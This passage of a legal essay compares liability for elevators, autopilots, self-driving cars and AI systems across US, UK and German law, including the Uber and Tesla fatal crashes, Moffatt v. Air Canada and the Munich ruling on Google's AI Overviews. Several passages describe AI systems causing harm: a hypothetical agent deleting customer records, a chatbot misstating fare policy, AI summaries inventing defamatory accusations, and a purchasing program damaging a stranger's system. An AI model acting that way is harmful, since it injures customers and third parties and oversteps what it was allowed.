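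Section 2101 is worded more strictly, requiring vehicles to be "safe and fit" and stating that no degree of care excuses a failure. Taken literally, that is strict liability, but Bove, who practices in California, explains that an injured passenger must still prove negligence. *CACI No. 903. Duty to Provide and Maintain Safe Equipment*, the official guidance for jury instructions, supports this reading by noting that a judge who explains the duty of utmost care may not need to explain section 2101 as well.

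The nondelegable duty can matter more than the level of care. California normally makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and similar losses. In *Koepnick v. Kashiwa*, the California Court of Appeal (2009) held that an owner with a nondelegable duty must pay all of these damages, so an injured person does not lose money if a contractor is insolvent. The judgment came to $5.1 million.

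In *Gomez*, which concerned a Disneyland ride, the California Supreme Court confirmed that roller coaster operators can owe a carrier's duty, as a California appeal court had held in 1934. Sebok (2005), in *The California Supreme Court's Ruling on the "Indiana Jones" Ride*, called the majority opinion bad common law reasoning. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that a park did not owe bumper-car riders a carrier's care because they steer and accelerate for themselves, unlike roller coaster riders, who hand over control of their movements.

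### What inspections added

An inspector can order repairs before anyone gets hurt. In April 1915, according to *Besner v. Cent. Trust Co. of New York*, the labor department told a building's owner to install self-closing gates or sliding doors at every opening of a freight elevator shaft. The department did not have to prove that the owner had been careless or caused an accident.

Inspections also produced evidence for later lawsuits. A clean report helped the owner win the second *Griffen* trial, and the city's repair order helped prove that both companies in *Mallor* knew of the defect. But passing an inspection did not guarantee a win. In *Haag*, an inspector had tested the door lock two days before the accident, and the court still said a jury should decide. The owner in *Koepnick* argued that California's elevator safety statute had replaced its nondelegable duty, but the court disagreed.

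These cases show who paid for accidents. They cannot show whether a stricter rule made elevators safer, because they include only accidents that led to lawsuits. A comparison of accident rates in California and New York, which chose different standards, would be better evidence. Neither Cullen nor Bartlett cited any figures when they debated the standard in 1901. Henn attributes safety bumpers and automatic stopping to the industry's concern for its image. Owners and manufacturers who expect to pay for accidents also have a reason to buy and build safer machines, but that incentive alone doesn't show that liability made machines safer. Claims that liability does damage can be just as poorly supported. In *Nalwa*, the majority feared that ordinary negligence claims would lead operators to abandon or alter recreational activities, and Justice Kennard objected in dissent that the majority offered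 no evidence for this.

### How far the comparison goes

Elevators are an attractive precedent for lawyers who think existing law can handle automated vehicles and AI. Courts asked what the owner, the maintenance company and the manufacturer had done, and someone often paid compensation. Courts never had to decide whether an automatic elevator was an agent. Alex Ross, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, lists elevators, horses and aircraft autopilots as possible but imperfect models for automated vehicles.

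Courts coped partly because an elevator decides so little. It moves up and down a closed shaft to a floor that someone has chosen. Engineers can list most of the dangerous failures in advance and build a device against each, such as a governor for excessive speed or a lock for a door that might open onto an empty shaft. When an elevator falls, nobody has to judge whether it made a sensible choice. An automated vehicle shares the road with people who behave unpredictably, and experts can disagree about whether it should have braked or swerved. Ross adds that elevator passengers have little control and few warnings, so courts find it hard to blame them, while a person in an automated vehicle may have had a chance to take over. Traffic law determines who counts as the driver.

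The carrier's duty might still apply to vehicles. Monarrez (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, proposes a similar duty for carmakers because their software controls the journey and they keep updating it after the sale. The reasoning in *Nalwa* supports such a duty to passengers in a fully automated car, who resemble roller coaster riders. It gives little support for a duty to people outside the car, such as Monarrez's own leading example, Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle killed in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed a road.

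*Res ipsa loquitur* would be harder to apply to AI agents. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records and nobody can find out why. If such systems sometimes fail despite careful design and supervision, a court may see the accident as more like the burst flywheel than the falling building. Control is also divided among the developer who trained the model, the deployer who gave it access to the records, and perhaps a user who typed the instruction, like the man who took hold of the freight elevator's lever. Fein suggested in *Mallor* that a court could draw the inference against everyone who shared control and leave them to explain, but he acknowledged that precedent on maintenance companies was against him. The evidence in *Rogers* may be a more practical model. Records of similar failures in the preceding months would help show that someone should have acted, even if the cause of the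 final failure is unknown.

Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, doubts that fault-based rules will last for automated vehicles. He argues that new machines change liability law through the frequency and severity of accidents, the difficulty of proving claims and the machines' usefulness to society. He expects a system like workers' compensation, in which victims receive limited damages without proving fault. Under such a system, Griffen's estate would have recovered something for an accident that no witness could explain, though perhaps less than a jury would have awarded.

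## Who is the driver when the car drives itself?

A pilot who switches on an autopilot stays at the controls, unlike an elevator passenger, who has nothing to do after pressing the button. Courts therefore had to decide how much attention the pilot still owed to other aircraft. On July 18, 1947, an army "Black Widow" fighter hit a small private plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing its pilot, Walter Hyde Jr., and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. The fighter was flying on autopilot, or "robot control", at 220 miles per hour. The fighter's pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds and had not seen the other plane. He learned of the collision only after returning to his base.

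In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal district court in Ohio held the government liable under a statute that makes it answer for its employees' negligence. Judge Freed wrote that "those in charge of a plane under robot control" had an "unavoidable" duty to keep a constant lookout. Even by the pilot's own account, the fighter had traveled almost a mile between looks. Freed awarded a total of $19,882.50 for the two deaths and the destroyed plane.

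Freed also described the fighter as "oblivious" to danger and "unmindful of its duty", as if the aircraft had duties of its own, but the result did not depend on that language. An autopilot of the 1940s could hold a course but could not detect other planes, so a person had to look for them. An automated vehicle also monitors the road, which removes the main reason for holding the person in the seat responsible.

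### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering organization, divides driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in a standard called J3016. The most important boundary for the law lies between Level 2 and Level 3:

- **Up to Level 2**, the system assists a human driver. It may steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, but the person must watch the road throughout.
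- **From Level 3**, the system performs the whole task of driving while it is engaged, including watching the road and responding to what happens there. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs nobody to take over as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its designers specified, such as certain streets or weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, despite its name. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, operate at Level 4.

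The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not on how well it does it. The *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, which also drafted UETA, relies on SAE's definitions. According to its comments, an automated driving system that fails is still an automated driving system. A manufacturer can therefore influence who counts as the driver. If it tells customers to watch the road, its product is driver assistance and the customer is driving, even if the car handles most trips without help.

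### Calling the system the driver

US federal safety standards for car manufacturers define a driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system". In 2015 Google asked how this applied to a car it was developing, which had no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2016), replied that no occupant of such a car could be its driver, and that it would interpret "driver" as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which was Google's self-driving system.

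Treating the system as the driver did not resolve all of Google's compliance problems. One standard required a brake that the driver operates by foot, which the system could not do. NHTSA accepted that the software might brake perfectly well, but a letter interpreting a rule could not change its plain words. Another standard required warning lights to be visible to the driver, which now meant the system. The agency had no test for whether a computer could detect them, so it could not confirm that the car complied. It invited Google to apply for exemptions in the meantime. The letter applied only to Google's design and addressed equipment, not who would pay after a crash.

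Texas has gone further and now treats the automated driving system itself as the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged, "including" for the purposes of traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* made this change from September 1, 2025, replacing a 2017 rule under which the system's owner counted as the operator "solely" for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic law. Because a computer cannot pay a fine, under a second provision any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, if a company runs the vehicle under a state authorization, to the company.

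The first provision applies to systems from Level 3 upward, but the second applies only to an "automated motor vehicle", which the statute defines as one capable of Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car speeds while its system is engaged, the system is the operator, but the statute does not name anyone to receive the ticket. A court might apply general traffic law instead and cite the person in the driver's seat, even though that person was not the operator.

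Replacing "solely" with "including" could matter in civil lawsuits too. An owner might argue that the system was operating the car for every legal purpose, so the owner cannot have driven it carelessly. If that argument succeeded, the injured person could still claim that the owner maintained the car badly or used it in unsuitable weather, but would lose the simplest claim, that a driver ran a red light.

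The public in Texas has protections beyond such claims. A vehicle operating with its automated driving system engaged must carry liability insurance, have a recording device and be able to come to a safe stop if the system fails. A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver must also get state authorization and give emergency services a plan for dealing with its vehicles. Operating without authorization is a crime, and each day counts as a separate offense.

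### Making a company the driver

The Uniform Law Commission avoided the problem of fining a computer by making a company the legal driver. Its act calls the company an automated-driving provider. The arrangement has three steps:

1. A company declares to the state that it will be the driver of certain automated vehicles. It must have a relevant qualification, such as having helped develop an automated driving system, and must state under penalty of perjury that it has sufficient evidence that its vehicles can obey the rules of the road.
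2. The company designates individual vehicles as its own responsibility.
3. The owner registers the vehicle. If no provider has designated it, the state cannot register it as an automated vehicle, so the owner cannot lawfully use it as one on public roads.

Companies choose whether to become providers, but few people would buy an automated car they could not register. A carmaker that wants to sell such cars therefore has to find a provider or become one.

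The provider must take "reasonable steps" to make its vehicles comply with traffic law. Designing a car that can cross a double yellow line to avoid an obstacle does not by itself break the law. But the provider gets the ticket when one of its vehicles is caught speeding, even if it took every reasonable step. The act leaves other legal remedies in place and does not determine who compensates an injured person.

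California's vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. That definition was little help to police in September 2025, when officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket.

Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a suspected traffic violation. The notice is not a fine, but the manufacturer must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict the company's permit. The practical threat to a large operator is losing permission to drive, which would cost it far more than any traffic fine.

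### Protecting the person in the driver's seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates responsibility for the driving from responsibility for the person in the car. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, submits the vehicle for government approval. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, this entity takes general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. Regulators can fine the entity or withdraw its authorization.

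A person who sits in position to control the vehicle while it drives itself is the "user-in-charge". This person commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge has not run a red light. The immunity has several limits:

- The user-in-charge loses it if the vehicle issues a "transition demand", a request to take control, and the time allowed for doing so runs out. An exception applies if the offense results from certain breaches of the vehicle's own authorization requirements.
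- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user chooses to leave the car there.
- It does not protect someone who tampers with the equipment to make the system work in places or conditions outside its authorization.
- It covers the way the vehicle drives but not the condition or qualifications of the person, so it does not excuse someone who is drunk or has no license.

For most other purposes, the user-in-charge counts as the driver. But the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* expressly prevents a court from treating the vehicle's behavior as something the user brought about when in fact the user did not. This is nearly the opposite of the tool rule, which treats whatever a machine does as the act of the person using it.

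A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey. Anyone who uses a vehicle without a driver or such an operator can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if the vehicle kills someone.

Much of this was still in preparation at the end of 2026, and the government expected to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027. The government introduced permits for driverless passenger services early, on May 15, 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that nobody had used this route. London's first robotaxis used technology from the British company Wayve and took bookings through Uber. They held ordinary private hire licenses, so the law required a human driver. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that a driverless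 service in the city needs a government permit and the consent of Transport for London, the local transport authority.

### Paying the victim before finding the fault

Britain dealt with compensation before penalties, in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the resulting injuries and for most property damage. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the vehicle had a defect, only that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident.

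The insurer can then claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as a manufacturer whose software was defective. The insurer may have to prove the defect, but it can more easily pay for experts and wait for the result than an injured cyclist can. The person in the driver's seat can claim for injuries too. The main exception is an accident wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was inappropriate to do so. A policy may also exclude claims by an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

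If the victim was partly to blame, the court reduces the compensation. Ordinarily it would compare the victim's fault with the driver's, but here there may be no driver. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* therefore treats the vehicle's behavior as if it were the insurer's fault, a legal fiction that lets the court compare that behavior with the victim's fault. These rules have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government has formally recognized as able to drive themselves safely.

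Germany reached a similar result with an older rule. Under section 7 of its Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries caused by its operation, even if the keeper was not careless. The keeper, usually the owner, is the person or business that has the use of the vehicle and pays its running costs. The main exception is an accident caused by an overwhelming outside event. An injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. Lawmakers kept the rule's basic principle for automated vehicles but doubled the maximum compensation for a death or injury from €5 million to €10 million.

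Under a 2017 amendment to German law, a person who switches on a highly automated driving function remains the driver. The driver may look away from the road but must take over without delay if the system signals them to or if something is obviously wrong. A 2021 amendment allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas, provided that a human "technical supervisor" is available who can shut the vehicle down remotely and approve its proposed maneuvers. The supervisor does not have to watch the journey continuously but must respond when the vehicle reports a problem. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor's liability.

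### What happened after three fatal crashes

The best-known American cases arose before most of these rules existed, and in each there was a person in the driver's seat.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, partly because its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-installed emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was in control.

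Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. Prosecutors alleged she had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages on another device. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber for poor safety planning and weak supervision of its operators. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

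Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The other two cases concerned driver assistance. On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot when his car left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected Riad's hand on the steering wheel, but the car's data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years of probation.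 A judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

*Benavides v. Tesla* was a civil case, so the jury could divide the blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. His car went through a stop sign at more than 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed the car had set. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

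In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

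McGee remained the driver throughout, and the jury gave him most of the blame. But the jury could also hold Tesla liable for making it too easy for a driver to stop paying attention, because the claims against the company concerned the product's design and warnings, not who was driving.

### Suspending a whole fleet

All three cases began with a death, but a regulator can act earlier. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV found the company's driverless freeway operations to be "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's robotaxis had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a widely viewed video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents had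 caused no collisions or injuries.

The restriction applied to Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that it remains in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, though California had no power to require this. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the affected areas.

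When a state suspends a person's license, it takes one driver off the road. But Waymo's cars run closely related software, and a weakness in one may exist in all, so it makes sense for a regulator to restrict the whole fleet. The DMV did not have to decide which car had broken which rule, or whether an engineer had been careless.

Texas would have had more difficulty acting this fast. If an authorized vehicle is in an unsafe condition and endangers the public, the state's motor vehicle department must send the company a notice and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem. The danger must have caused serious bodily injury or be likely to cause it. The company can then ask for a review, and any restriction takes effect only when the decision is final. If the company requests a further hearing and does not get one within 60 days of that decision, the restriction ends automatically. This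 procedure protects companies from hasty decisions, but it makes the department slower to act on a dangerous vehicle than on a company's failure to update its documents, for which it can suspend an authorization immediately.

### One collision under four sets of rules

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat runs a red light because its software misread a temporary traffic signal, and the car breaks a cyclist's leg. One company developed the software, owns the car and runs the service with all the necessary permits. Its remote staff received no warning before the crash, and the cyclist did nothing wrong. The table assumes that Britain's 2024 Act is fully in force.

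| Place | Who is fined | Who pays the cyclist | Who may be prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The company, as holder of the authorization | The company or its insurer, if the cyclist proves negligence or a defect | Nobody for driving; a person or company only for its own criminal conduct |
| California | Nobody automatically; the company receives a notice of noncompliance | The company or its insurer, if the cyclist proves negligence or a defect | The same as in Texas |
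| Great Britain | The company, if a regulator finds that it breached its duties | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | Nobody for driving; the company or its managers if they hid safety information |
| Germany | Nobody for the red light itself; the company or technical supervisor for breaching their own duties | The company, as keeper, through its insurer and without proof of fault | The technical supervisor or another employee whose own negligence caused the injury |

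The cyclist's position varies more by jurisdiction than the company's. In Britain and Germany, the cyclist need only prove that the car caused the injury. In Texas and California, the cyclist must show why the software misread the signal or prove the company's fault another way. A clear violation such as running a red light would help, and the company might well settle. But if the company shows that it tested the system thoroughly and that the failure was very rare, the cyclist could face the same difficulty as the estate of Walter Griffen, whose elevator fell for reasons no witness could explain. A passenger in the robotaxi might be better off than the cyclist if a court imposed a common carrier's duty on the company.

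The results change again if the vehicle is a privately owned Level 4 car with its owner reading in the driver's seat. In Texas, the owner gets the ticket, although the statute treats the system as the operator and the owner could not have known about the signal. Under the Uniform Law Commission's act, the ticket goes to the automated-driving provider. In Britain, the owner is a user-in-charge and commits no driving offense, and the insurer still pays the cyclist. In Germany, if the car operates under the 2017 rules, the owner remains the driver and avoids personal fault only if the car issued no request to take over and nothing obvious had gone wrong. As keeper, the owner is still liable to the cyclist, but the insurer pays.

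Texas's rule is the hardest to justify in this variation. A fine is supposed to encourage better driving, but the owner cannot retrain the software. The rule may be convenient for the police, since every car has a registered owner. The owner could try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but few would bother for a fine of a few hundred dollars.

### Do human supervisors take the blame for the machine?

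The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system and its maker by absorbing blame for a failure the operator had little control over.

The criminal cases seem to support this. Vasquez and Riad were convicted, while Uber and Tesla faced no charges over those deaths. Uber had chosen the software, turned off the emergency braking and removed the second operator, but prosecutors charged only the person it employed to watch the road.

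But the drivers could have intervened. Police in Tempe estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 40 feet short of Herzberg. Riad could have braked when his car left the freeway and approached a red light at 74 miles per hour. McGee was looking for his phone. Each driver knew, or should have known, that a person had to watch the road while the system was driving. In these cases, the law was not punishing people for accidents that no human could have prevented.

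They do support a narrower criticism. People struggle to stay alert while watching a machine that almost never requires them to act, and the better it works, the harder this becomes. A company that gives someone this job can predict that their attention will fail. It can use cameras to check where they are looking, shorten their shifts or put a second person in the car. If it does none of these things, the lapse is partly a result of how the company arranged the work. Criminal law has trouble reflecting this because a prosecutor usually has to prove the fault of a particular defendant, and one distracted driver is easier to prosecute than a series of management decisions. The jury in *Benavides* could consider both the driver's conduct and the company's, so its division of the blame is more convincing than the outcome in Tempe.

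Elish's argument is strongest when a system hands over control too late. Federal investigators studied 16 crashes in which Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles or similar obstacles, and reported in 2022 that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than a second before impact. Under a legal test based only on who was in control at the moment of the crash, the driver would be the human, who had no time to react.

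Under the Uniform Law Commission's definition, automated operation ends only when a human deliberately ends it, so a passenger does not become the driver just because the system stops working. If a person grabs the wheel to avoid a crash that the system is about to cause, the commission's comments suggest that automated operation may legally continue until the danger has passed, caused harm or grown worse. The person can therefore try to prevent the crash without automatically taking on the blame.

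Britain's solution depends on the length of the transition period, because the user-in-charge has immunity until it ends. If the car caused the problem before then, the user is still protected after taking over, unless they drive worse than a careful and competent driver would in the circumstances. That standard is sensible because even a competent driver needs time to understand a situation after looking up from a book. But an unrealistically short period would put people back in the position Elish described. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also requires a defendant who claims immunity to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired, so they will need access to the vehicle's data.

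Germany's technical supervisor may be at greater legal risk. The supervisor sees the road only through the vehicle's sensors and may have to approve a maneuver using incomplete information. A court could be inclined to blame the supervisor for that approval. The statute limits this risk by requiring the supervisor to respond to reported problems but not to monitor the vehicle constantly. The keeper's insurance covers claims for compensation but doesn't protect the supervisor from prosecution.

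None of these protections would have helped Riad or McGee, because they apply only to automated driving. A driver using Level 2 assistance has to watch the road at all times, just as the army pilot did in 1947, and has no immunity. This gives a manufacturer a legal reason to keep its system at Level 2 even after the system can drive for long periods without help. If the manufacturer declares the system automated, it may become the driver or have to answer to a regulator for the driving, whereas a customer who is told to keep watching gets the ticket and faces any prosecution. The manufacturer's main remaining risk is a lawsuit like *Benavides*, in which the victim has to prove that the product or its warnings were defective.

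## Can a company say that its AI system acted on its own?

In *Benavides*, Tesla could blame the driver for the crash. A company whose AI system answers customers or carries out tasks with no employee involved has no human operator to blame, so its lawyers may be tempted to blame the system itself. If a court agreed that the system had acted on its own, the injured person would have a claim only against the software, which owns nothing.

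### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a last-minute flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the site's chatbot advised that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare before the flight or within 90 days afterward. It also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which contradicted this. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on November 17. Air Canada refused because it did not accept applications after travel. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the link led to the correct policy.

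Moffatt claimed C$880 from the airline in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who relies on it. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary, sets out what Moffatt had to prove and what tribunal member Christopher Rivers found in February 2024:

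1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt relied on the statement, and it was reasonable to do so.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, having taken a last-minute flight that would have been out of the question at full fare.

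Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including tribunal fees.

The case is famous for the claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's description of what the airline's position amounted to "in effect", though many accounts attribute them to Air Canada. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. That argument would be just as surprising if it were made about human staff, since a company is ordinarily responsible for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work. Air Canada would therefore still have been liable if the chatbot had been called an agent. Rivers did not need to use that label, because he held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site,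 whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

Rivers's finding that Air Canada was careless is less secure. Although the chatbot's false statement counted as the airline's own, Moffatt still had to show negligence. Rivers relied on Air Canada's failure to explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. That failure is relevant to whether Moffatt was right to trust the chatbot, but hardly relevant to how carefully the airline had tested it. McCarthy Tétrault points out that Air Canada offered no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline might have defended itself by describing the chatbot's training and testing, or by citing a disclaimer in its terms of use. A company with better evidence could lose on attribution, as Air Canada did, and still win the case.

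The chatbot may not have been a modern AI system. Moffatt used it weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Rivers had no evidence of whether it composed its answers or selected them from a script. In earlier cases, including *State Farm*, courts had already held companies responsible for programs that follow fixed instructions.

### Google's summaries in Munich

There was no such doubt about the system in a German case from 2026. Google's search engine displays summaries written by a generative model, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results. In January 2026, two related Munich publishing companies found that a search for the name of their online shop together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German for "scam", produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Google's autocomplete function had suggested the second word. The summary listed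 practices including trapping customers in subscriptions and changing names to avoid being identified, and it advised readers on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else.

The publishers' lawyers complained by e-mail on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. By the April hearing, Google's summaries had changed and now included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the other business.

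The publishers asked the Munich Regional Court I for a preliminary injunction. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records four main defenses:

- Google only displayed other people's information automatically. Under German precedents on search results and autocomplete, it had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation, and the complaints had not shown one.
- The links made it clear to readers that the content came from elsewhere, and people know not to trust AI blindly.
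- The publishers had not proved the statements false. Customers on review sites had complained of subscriptions that they paid for and never received.
- The disputed text had disappeared, so there was no danger of repetition.

On May 28, 2026, the court rejected all four and granted most of what the publishers wanted. It held that the summaries were Google's own statements because the AI had reworded the material under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages. More importantly, the summaries contained accusations that no linked page made, including the supposed connection with the other business. Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms, so it had to accept the output as its own.

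The judges also explained why the precedents on search engines did not apply. People need search engines to find things on the internet, and a search company cannot investigate every page it lists. But people can search without AI summaries, and Google can compare a summary with its source pages. If Google had to react only to obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. Readers' ability to check the links did not excuse Google, since a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it.

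The court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the opinions in the summary came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. This reasoning is compatible with the holding that the words were Google's own if responsibility for a publication depends on control over it, while protection of an opinion depends on someone holding it. Otherwise, it may seem strange to call an opinion Google's statement when nobody at Google held it. The court also gave the 

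opinions little weight because they rested on false facts.

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. The court refused to ban two of the alleged statements because one did not appear in the summaries and the publishers had failed to disprove the other, a claim that they worked with a debt collection firm.

The ruling is narrower than headlines suggested. German law allows an injunction against someone who interferes with another's rights even if that person was not at fault, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had been careless, the weak point in *Moffatt*. An injunction does not compensate the publishers for lost customers, and a claim for damages would ordinarily require fault. The judges also left open whether Google must check a summary before anybody complains, because these publishers had complained twice.

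The decision may not last, as Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company maintains that its summaries "reflect" information already on the web. That is a poor description of this case, because the judges could not find the accusation on any of the linked pages.

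A different obstacle in American law is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet services from liability for content that someone else provides. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI summaries rewrite their sources much as a newspaper writer does (Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*), which would put them outside the rationale for that protection. He also calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but a complaints department could not handle even a small fraction of that many errors.

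### California removes the defense

California's legislature addressed the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada before a court had accepted it. Its bill AB 316 became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and took effect on January 1, 2026.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". An old vending machine or elevator probably falls outside this definition because it follows fixed rules rather than inferring its outputs. This exclusion matters little because the owner would have trouble claiming that such a machine acted on its own.

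Subdivision (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the company that trained a model, the business that adapted it and the customer who ran it. The argument is not a legal defense, and because the defendant may not assert it either, the jury should not hear it.

Under the first paragraph of subdivision (c), a defendant may still present any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". An affirmative defense is one that the defendant has to prove. The wording is loose, because the plaintiff usually has to prove causation and foreseeability, and the defendant need only cast doubt on them. The second paragraph preserves evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", so a defendant can ask the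 jury to assign part of the blame to someone else. The statute does not define "entity", but including the AI system would make little sense, since a defendant could then blame the machine, which subdivision (b) forbids.

The exceptions seem to respond to the bill's opponents. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. They named causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, the three subjects that subdivision (c) now mentions.

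In the earlier example, a purchasing program damaged a stranger's computer system while searching for suppliers. The stranger files suit in California against the company that used the program.

| The company's argument | May it make the argument? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program did this by itself, so the company is not responsible | No | Subdivision (b) |
| The stranger's system had already failed before the program connected to it | Yes | Causation |
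| Nothing in testing or a year of use suggested that the program could do this | Yes | Foreseeability |
| The company restricted the program's access and monitored its work | Yes | The stranger must still prove carelessness |
| The developer changed the underlying model without warning | Yes | Fault of another company |
| The stranger had left the system open to anyone on the internet | Yes | Fault of the stranger |

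The first and third arguments rely on much the same evidence. To show that the harm was unforeseeable, the company will describe a program that behaved in a way nobody had asked for or expected. A juror could easily conclude that the program was to blame, which the statute forbids the company to argue. A judge might have to explain that the evidence is relevant only to what the company should have anticipated.

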